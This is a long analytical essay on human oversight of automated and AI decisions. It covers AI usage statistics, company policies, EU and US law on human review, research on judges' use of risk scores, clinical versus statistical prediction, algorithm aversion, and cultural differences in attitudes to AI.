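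In Claude's chat application, augmentation and automation are almost equally common. Kulveit and colleagues cite 52% for augmentation, up from 47% earlier in 2025. PPC Land dates the 52% to November 2025 and reports 53% for February 2026. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more, and their traffic was the source of the 77% automation figure that Anthropic published in September 2025.

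By February 2026 the automated share of the business traffic had fallen sharply. People may have become more involved, but the fall may also reflect the growing share of traffic from Claude Code, which splits one programming job into many small requests. Anthropic labels each request as a separate task, so the tasks it counts may be fragments of larger automated jobs.

The comparison between consumers and businesses is also rough, because many people use the chat application at work. In February 2026, 42% of its conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, which leaves about 46% for work.

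Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the latest in the series, compares products but gives no new overall split. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human request. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chats on a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task, and a gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. A product's design may therefore influence how far people stay involved, although people who already want to delegate probably choose Claude Code.

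The March report found that users who had joined at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over a task with a single instruction and more likely to develop it over several rounds. Their conversations were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed, after Anthropic adjusted for differences in task, model and country. This can be consistent with the finding that experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions, because a person can discuss the goal at length and then let the agent choose the commands.

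These labels don't measure oversight, because a user may check delegated work carefully or accept everything the AI says in a long conversation. The June report's survey of 9,700 users has a similar limit. Heavy delegators said they learned as much from using AI as other people did, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a loss of skill.

### What companies say they prohibit

In surveys of executives, companies appear to be tightening control. A survey released by the consultancy KPMG in October 2026 found that the share of technology companies barring autonomous decisions in some high-risk uses rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter, according to Blake (2026) in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*.

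The size of the jump is a reason for caution. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) for the previous quarter covered 100 leaders of US technology companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. If the October survey was about as large, a rise of 45 percentage points would almost never occur by chance alone. But other answers in the series have also changed sharply. The share of technology leaders who said that access to cheaper models influenced their strategy rose by 40 points in one quarter. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q3 2025* (2025) reported a rise from 45% to 61% in the share of companies requiring human-in-the-loop oversight of agents. Large companies rarely rewrite their policies that quickly, so some of the movement probably comes from changes in who answered or how they understood the question.

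Companies outside the technology sector appear to have similar rules. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in a survey by KPMG, which sells advice on managing AI, 43% of businesses had designated high-risk uses where agents may not act autonomously, and nearly 60% planned to have employees validate each of an agent's outputs. The second figure reflects what executives intend, and it is hard to believe that so many companies actually check every output if their agents produce anything like the volume that agents do at Anthropic.

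Even if the rise to 67% is real, it doesn't show that companies are automating less. Blake reports that every technology organisation in the survey had deployed agents. A bank could reserve loan refusals for its staff, partly for legal reasons, and let agents do everything else. If more companies did this, the number with at least one prohibition would rise even as people checked a smaller share of the work.

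### Agents on freelance projects

How much human review a company needs depends on how often its agents do acceptable work alone. The Remote Labor Index measures this by giving agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counting how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%.

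An agent that fails on most projects can still save a company money if its failures are cheap to spot. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $20 and succeeds 41.3% of the time, and checking the result costs $60. A company that always tries the agent first, and hires the freelancer when the result isn't good enough, pays an average of about $432 per project. The saving disappears if checking costs more than about $228. Checking a translation into a language nobody at the company reads could easily cost that much.

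The example assumes that the checker never accepts bad work and judges only finished results. A professional who corrected the agent halfway through might rescue some of the failures, but the index scores agents working alone, so it doesn't measure how often this would work. Agents are also improving rapidly, which makes any division of work temporary. A company that designed its process around an agent with a 2.5% success rate would have had good reason to redesign it a year later.

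### Replacing staff, and bringing them back

So far, companies seem to use agents more to avoid hiring than to dismiss people. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two-thirds of these companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating a job that someone held. Neely cautions that the vendor was interviewing its own customers. Companies may also be more willing to talk about vacancies they didn't fill than about people they dismissed.

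One company in the study used an agent instead of human reviewers to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could query its databases with AI. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. Bainbridge had the same worry about who would succeed the experienced operators of automated plants.

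Some companies have cut jobs too early. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced the number of calls staff had to take. The employees' union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the employees keep them. It had misjudged how much work remained, and could have discovered this by running the system for longer before announcing the cuts.

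Klarna, a Swedish payments company, kept its AI assistant for most customer service enquiries but brought back people for customers who needed or wanted one. In 2024 it said the assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. Later that year it put the assistant's work at the equivalent of 853 agents, more than before it resumed hiring, although news reports often treat the change as a complete reversal. Both figures are Klarna's own, and they don't measure the quality of the assistant's work.

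## Courts, public agencies and the legal duty to keep a person involved

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank could choose to remove people and bring them back, but courts and public agencies often have less choice, because many laws require human involvement in decisions about someone's money, rights or liberty. Lawmakers are still adding such rules. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government, from the White House's policy framework to state bills.

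### The GDPR and the AI Act

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

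A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software decides. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* argues that companies can do this merely by setting up a human review department. Regulators and courts have made this harder. European data protection regulators say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that token review is not enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, which had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated means. Uber's staff had reviewed the cases, but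 the court considered their review little more than symbolic.

A reviewer's signature alone therefore doesn't satisfy Article 22. But somebody has to challenge the decision, and people who are refused rarely know how long the reviewer spent on their case.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, when a company designs the system. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in policing, hiring, education and lending. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, official text). The table lists what overseers must be able to do, with invented examples for software that flags possible benefit fraud.

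| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The official knows that it performs badly on self-employed people |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She remembers that a convincing flag may be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of fraud |
| Disregard or override the output | She pays a claim that the software flagged |
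| Interrupt the system | She halts it after a faulty update |

An agency could meet most of these requirements with a human on the loop. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

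Article 14 of the EU AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it divides responsibility unevenly between the system's provider and the organisation that uses it. The provider has to make overseers aware of the bias, but the organisation controls their workload and incentives. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a language model.

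These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them a few days before that date. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the law firm Garrigues. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was to let companies see the technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has already published guidance on Article 14, so McClune (2026) slightly overstates the problem in *AI’s human in the loop means you* by complaining that overseers must have competence, training and authority, but that nobody says how to arrange this or who the person is.

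### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons

The US Department of Defense's rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that the people who command or operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. War on the Rocks explains that the directive intentionally does not require a human in the loop, although people often think it requires a person to approve each attack.

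The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of human judgment suits every situation. A ship under missile attack may have to fire faster than anyone can approve each shot. Its commander can still exercise judgment beforehand by deciding when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at. A weapon could therefore comply with the directive even if nobody approved the specific target it hit.

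The directive requires rigorous checks of weapons' hardware and software as well as human judgment. The Department of Defense says that the weapons must also have performed well under realistic conditions. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive. Gallego (2026), a US senator, told the defence secretary he was concerned about any revision that compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not say what that judgment would look like. Putting the phrase into law would make it harder to drop, but violations would still be difficult to identify.

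### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people cannot do the oversight asked of them, because they accept the algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. He also found that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can present the human reviewer as the safeguard, so it has less reason to fix the algorithm or give it up.

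In a 2016 case, Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to use such scores, partly because judges could disregard them. It required written warnings about the scores' limits, but not evidence that judges could tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones.

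In another example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he did not commit, after face recognition software matched his photograph to the thief's image. The police were supposed to treat a match only as a lead, so in principle a detective had to check it before an arrest. This requirement didn't protect Williams, but it allowed officials to blame careless detective work instead of their decision to use the software.

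Green proposes "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

Gathering the required evidence takes time, and delay does harm if the algorithm is better than current practice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and others. In it, an algorithm that decided whom to detain before trial could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Green's procedure would require close examination of the algorithm but not of the unaided officials who keep making the decisions in the meantime.

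Some failures of oversight also come from working conditions, which a law could change. Green himself told the Financial Times that overseers are on a tight schedule and have many cases to review (Ford School, 2025). Company staff who are asked to approve every step an AI agent takes have a similar problem. Aviation regulators limit how long pilots may work, but Article 14 sets no limit on how many cases an overseer may handle.

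### Accountability, appeals and unusual cases

Defenders of human involvement can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Imai and colleagues (2020) write in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that people still make many important decisions partly to preserve human agency and accountability. A judge has to explain a sentence, and a higher court can overturn it. A person can also notice facts the software never receives. For example, an algorithm may count a missed court date against a defendant who was in hospital that day.

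These benefits require the person to pay attention and have the power to change the result, but the person doesn't have to approve every case. An appeal brings a case to an official only when someone objects, and the person objecting usually supplies the missing fact. An official with 20 contested decisions can examine them far more carefully than one who has to approve 2,000. But people who are ill, afraid or unaware of their rights may never appeal.

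### The moral crumple zone

Holding a person accountable for a system can be unfair if they have little real control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator."

Her main historical example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.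 Managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters, and designers had built a control room that misled its users, but the operators took most of the public blame.

Elish also discusses Air France 447 and the 2018 Uber crash. Events in the Uber case after her article appeared fit her argument. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, even though investigators had also criticised Uber's safety culture. The operator did bear some blame, because an attentive operator would have had time to respond. Elish's concept is most useful where an operator could not have done better with the information available, as was largely true at Three Mile Island.

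Elish chose famous accidents and relied heavily on press coverage, so her cases don't show how often this happens. Official investigators can also spread responsibility more widely than journalists do, as French investigators did in their report on Air France 447.

### How judges use risk scores

American courts provide a good test of these arguments. Many judges receive a score estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, but the law leaves the decision to the judge. Most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas, not modern AI.

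Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent crimes, the aim was to keep low-risk offenders out of prison and jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to incarceration. Those who barely qualified were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative received one. Overall incarceration did not change, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

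Many of the judges' departures from the scores involved young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so they receive higher scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. The table shows how the scores changed the treatment of defendants under 23 relative to older ones, and the change predicted by a simulation in which judges always followed the recommendations.

| | Actual change | With full compliance |
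|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

These judges were pursuing a goal that the score left out, so not every departure was a mistake. In the published version of their paper (2024), Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence to the scores would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Discretion also contributed to growing racial disparities in the courts that responded most to the scores, because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than black defendants with the same score.

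Bail is a stricter test of judges' predictions, because in many places judges may legally consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but the study covered only 62 judges, so that group is about six people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges seemed to respond to useful details, such as aggravating circumstances, while the weaker ones jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

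This supports Green's claim that people are poor at correcting algorithms, but not the common fear that people will simply obey them. In Kentucky, where the law made release without a cash payment the default for lower-risk defendants, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge overruled that default about two-thirds of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence that judges over-rely on scores. But judges are unusually independent, and a junior official whose manager expects agreement with the software may behave very differently.

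The Virginia study also suggests that blame can shift from a person to a machine, the reverse of what Elish describes. The state introduced a score for sex offenders that allowed longer sentences for those at high risk but recommended no reductions for anyone. Sentences nevertheless fell on average. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face more criticism for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have. One possible explanation for the shorter sentences is that a low score protects judges from that criticism, which makes leniency safer for them.

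### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The best evidence on whether scores improve decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. For two and a half years, a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, in a randomly chosen half of eligible bail hearings. In each hearing, the judge chose between releasing the defendant on a written promise to return and requiring cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from the trial. The percentages below are calculated from its published counts.

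| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Assessment recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the score brought the judge's decisions slightly closer to its recommendations, but had almost no effect on how often the judge required bail.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions were right, because nobody can observe how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved without that condition. Random assignment partly solves this because the cases with the score and the cases without it should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released on a promise, even though nobody knows that share. If the judge releases 60 such people per 100 cases without the score and 62 with it, the score must have prevented two unnecessary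 demands for bail per 100 cases.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions, as measured by missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. The result was similar for men and women and for white and non-white defendants.

No group in the trial used the assessment alone to decide cases, but the researchers had its recommendation for every case, so they could calculate upper and lower limits on how well it would have done. Used alone, both the assessment and Llama 3, a 2024 language model given the same facts, would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The judge could hear the lawyers and see details that neither system had, which may explain part of the advantage. Giving the judge the score only when several risks were high would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

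These interim data cover about 40% of the trial's cases and come from one county and one simple instrument. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial, in Utah, to look for ways to improve the same assessment. The Wisconsin result also conflicts with Kleinberg's simulation, in which the algorithm outperformed judges. That algorithm was more sophisticated and the judges were different, so both findings could be right.

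### Working teams or signatures

The judge in Dane County departed from about a quarter of the machine's recommendations even after seeing the score, so the judge was not simply approving them. The law had left the decision to a person, but the judge did no better with the score than without it.

Judges are probably well placed to oversee automated systems because they have legal authority, secure positions and information of their own, and must be able to defend their decisions in public. The Uber reviewers in the Amsterdam case apparently had too little influence for the court to count their involvement as real. Even when the law requires human involvement, reviewers are more likely to simply sign off on the machine's output if they lack power, time or facts that the machine doesn't have. The AI Act requires overseers to have authority, but Article 14 does not require anyone to measure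 whether they improve decisions.

Dane County shows that an agency can skip that step even when it is running a trial. The county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that from January 2020 judges would receive the score for every eligible defendant in custody. Imai and colleagues published their first analysis in December 2020.

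A stronger duty would require agencies to compare decisions made with and without the machine, and to publish how often reviewers override it and how often those overrides are correct. The US weapons directive comes closer to this than the European rules in one respect, because it requires realistic testing before use. Without such evidence, a legal duty to involve a person mainly ensures that someone can be held responsible, which is valuable only if that person could have changed the decision.

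## How attitudes, framing and culture affect adoption

Courts and public agencies keep people in their decisions because the law requires it, but many professions have kept decisions manual without any such requirement. Psychologists, for example, have had evidence since the 1950s that simple formulas usually predict patients' behaviour at least as well as experts do, yet most went on relying on their own judgement.

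### Clinicians against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. A clinician can weigh the facts mentally, perhaps after discussing them with colleagues, or a formula can combine them the same way every time. The formula can use the same facts as the clinician, including a nurse's rating or a psychiatrist's impression.

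In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades using test scores, school records, questionnaires and an interview. A formula that used only an aptitude test and school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that formulas equalled or beat clinicians in all of the roughly 20 comparisons available by 1954.

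William Grove and others later combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, such as diagnoses and parole violations. Formulas were clearly better in 64 studies and clinicians in eight, with little difference in the other 64. The researchers counted a difference as clear if it was about as large as that between 50% and 60% accuracy. In most studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used, and more. Their training and experience made little difference to how they compared with the formula.

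Clinicians are less accurate than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated how each of 29 clinicians used a personality test to tell psychosis from neurosis. Each formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because the clinicians didn't always apply their own rules. The gain was small, but other researchers have found it repeatedly.

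These studies compare a person alone with a formula alone, so they don't show what the two could achieve together. Clinicians often object that they use both. Grove and Meehl answer that if a formula predicts an applicant will succeed and the admissions committee predicts failure, a dental school must still admit or reject the applicant. That is true of a single decision, but a school can decide in advance when to follow the formula and when to follow the committee, as deferral does.

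Meehl himself gave an argument for letting people overrule formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but we then learn that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone would ignore the formula. Grove and Meehl reply that if clinicians' exceptions were usually this good, clinicians would predict better than formulas, and they don't. But they concede that many of clinicians' disagreements with formulas may come from inconsistency rather than deliberate exceptions, and that this could hide a few good corrections. In 1996 they knew of no study that separated the two. Research on American bail judges has since examined deliberate overrides and found that only about one judge in ten improved on the algorithm.

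Grove and Meehl list 17 objections to formulas. Some clinicians said that every patient is unique, or that statistics treat people as objects. Grove and Meehl respond that a patient considering a risky operation would want to know how often it kills people, and would not accept "you are unique" as an answer. Other clinicians had no formula for their task, or doubted that one from another clinic would suit their patients. Grove and Meehl don't regard a missing formula as an argument against formulas, but it explains why some clinicians who don't resist formulas still work without one.

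They suspect that the real causes include fear of unemployment, professional pride, attachment to theories and a general dislike of computers that outperform people. They consider poor scientific education the biggest cause, since many clinicians had never heard of the research. These are plausible guesses by two committed advocates of formulas, who did not measure anyone's motives.

### When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

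In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people lose confidence in an algorithm when they see it make mistakes. In their main task, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Before the main round, some participants saw how the model had done on 15 students, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

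Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across five experiments, this held even for people who had also seen the human forecasts, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen its errors. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

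The size of the effect varied. In the first experiment, the published tests imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model. In two online experiments about air passenger numbers, the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.15. People's errors were almost twice as large as the model's in those two experiments, so a bigger advantage for the model may reduce aversion to it, although the task and the participants also differed.

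These participants had to choose between the model alone and a person alone. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey added options in between. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 school students ranked on a maths test. They knew the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
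|---|---|
| Use its forecasts unchanged | 32% |
| Replace up to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Adjust every forecast by up to 10 points | 76% |

People who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 points changed them by only 4.7 points on average. In another experiment, a much stricter limit on adjustments did not make people less willing to use the model. People seemed to want some control over the forecasts but did not need much.

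Adjustments often make a good model's forecasts worse, but allowing them can improve the overall result because more people use the model. Suppose people forecasting alone are wrong by 24 points, the unchanged model by 17.5 and the adjusted model by 18.5. If 32% of people use the unchanged model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is about 21.9 points. If 76% use the adjustable model, it falls to about 19.8. An organisation that can apply the unchanged model without asking anyone would reduce the error further, to 17.5. Letting people adjust forecasts is therefore most useful where they are free to ignore the model, as many professionals are.

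Other experiments found a preference for algorithmic advice rather than an aversion to it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people advice on questions such as how popular a song would be, and found that they followed it more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. The experiments also found that professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

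The two sets of results are fairly consistent. In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not yet seen the model make a mistake were also more confident in it than in the human forecaster. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms, especially compared with a stranger's advice, but become less willing to use them after seeing errors or when an algorithm would replace their own judgement. Participants were more likely to choose the model when the alternative was another person's forecasts than when it was their own.

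Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes another explanation, that people accept algorithms when deciding for others but not for themselves. This explanation fits the 2015 experiments poorly, because the participants who avoided the model were predicting other people's performance.

Surveys and simple choices also show little sign of a general dislike of algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* found that people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings, and that many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that consumers preferred an algorithm to make decisions about them in a range of scenarios, especially if it had a practical advantage. If staff refuse to use a system, their company should therefore look for a specific cause, such as an early mistake that everyone remembers.

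### Changing only the description

The experiments by Logg and colleagues are also evidence on framing, because they varied what people believed about the source of the advice. This belief affected what people did, not only what they said they liked. But a label that makes people follow advice more closely improves their performance only if the advice is better than their own judgement. If the advice is wrong, the label increases over-reliance.

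In *Can Computers Be Teammates?* (1996), Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon had 56 people work on a problem with a computer. Those who learned that they and the computer were interdependent thought its information was better and friendlier, and followed it more closely. Giving the person and the computer a shared team identity had no such effect. Beliefs about how the work is organised may therefore matter more than whether designers call the software a tool or a teammate. A teammate label might have more effect now, because current AI can hold a conversation and do far more than the computers of 1996.

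In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that consumers were reluctant to accept medical care from AI, partly because they expected it to overlook what was unusual about them. This concern did not deter them when the AI supported a human provider's decision instead of replacing it.

Describing AI as assistance implies that it supports human decisions, which is a different design from full automation. Patients may have good reasons to prefer that a doctor make the final decision. If a hospital calls its software an assistant but its doctors approve every result without checking it, patients may accept the system because they expect human judgement that they won't get.

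What people like, what they use and how well they perform can also diverge. In experiments on cognitive forcing, which made people think before seeing the AI's advice, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The three measures mostly agreed in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments on adjustable forecasts. People who could adjust the model were more satisfied, more willing to use it again and less likely to lose confidence in it after an error. But people with limited freedom to adjust it performed better over time than people with unlimited freedom.

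These framing experiments measured reactions to a description over a short period, often among people with no professional stake in the task. They don't show whether calling a system a teammate still has any effect after employees have used it for six months and know what it can do, which is the question that matters most to employers.

### Countries, professions and workplaces

Culture may affect what people want from AI. Psychologists have found that European Americans tend to see themselves as separate from their surroundings and able to shape them, while Chinese people tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings and influenced by them. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this difference extends to AI by surveying 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about an imaginary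 system, such as one that manages a home or analyses team meetings, and described their ideal version of it.

| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Variation linked to group (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling AI (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connecting with AI (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preference for AI that can influence people (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

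The last row averages nine choices, each between two kinds of AI, for example one with little autonomy and one with more, or one without emotions and one with them. A score of 2 would mean a person always chose the more influential kind.

The groups differed least on control, which Chinese participants also considered important on average. The survey therefore gives little reason to think people in China would welcome AI without human control. Their stronger wish for connection might make human-machine teams more attractive there. But an AI with more autonomy could also do more of the work alone, so the results don't predict whether a Chinese company would prefer a team or full automation.

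The samples were small and not closely matched. The Chinese participants were about nine years younger than the European Americans on average, and 70% of them were men, compared with 46%. The differences in preference remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but other differences between the groups could still have affected the results. Ge and colleagues also say they don't know whether these preferences predict how people actually use AI.

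A much larger survey, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about their trust in AI and their use of it. People in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI (57%, compared with 39% in advanced economies) and reported using it more. This is consistent with attitudes affecting adoption, but using AI may also increase trust. Culture need not be the cause of the difference, because emerging economies also have younger populations and often fewer doctors, teachers and other experts to consult.

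Attitudes can differ just as sharply between occupations within one country. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations. On average, workers were positive about having AI do 46.1% of the tasks surveyed, but only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. One worker in that sector wanted AI to make the work less repetitive but insisted on "No content creation."

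Both a profession's culture and the work itself may explain part of this gap. Across all the occupations, people were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) or tasks whose automation might put them out of a job (−0.22). The findings on experience are mixed. The experienced forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues relied less on algorithms, but workers with more than ten years in their occupation wanted slightly more automation than those with one or two years. People may be happy to hand over a tedious task completely and still resist advice on work they consider their expertise.

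Habits can also differ within one organisation. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina, 2022) describes three departments of a US hospital where radiologists used AI tools. In all three, the AI often disagreed with the radiologists without explaining why. Radiologists in only one department consistently used the AI's results in their final decisions, and they routinely investigated how its conclusions related to their own. Those in the other two had the software but did not let it affect their decisions. Because the departments used different tools for different diagnoses, the study can't establish how much of the difference came from their habits. But it illustrates why counting the hospitals that have bought AI can overstate how many rely on it.

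### What the Human Agency Scale survey counted

In their survey, Shao and colleagues also asked workers how they would share tasks with AI. Between January and May 2025, workers rated 844 computer-based tasks from their own occupations, such as assessing the risk of a loan. The researchers asked 52 AI experts what the technology of the time could do. Both groups used the Human Agency Scale, which ranks tasks by how much human involvement they need.

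| Level | How the task gets done |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI agent handles it entirely alone |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to do its best |
| H3 | The person and the agent are equal partners and do better than either alone |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to succeed |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement |

In the survey's best-known result, H3, or "equal partnership", was the dominant level in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). This is a share of occupations, not of workers or tasks, so it does not mean that 45% of workers want to be equal partners with AI. Many of an occupation's tasks can be at levels other than the dominant one.

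Workers rated how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively" if an AI system assisted, not what they wanted. The answer for H3 was labelled "Moderate Collaboration Needed", though workers also saw a guide to the five levels. A worker could choose it and still wish the AI could do the whole task. It was also the middle option of five, which people may choose when they are unsure. The definition of H3 includes synergy, but nobody tested whether a person and an AI would do better together on these tasks.

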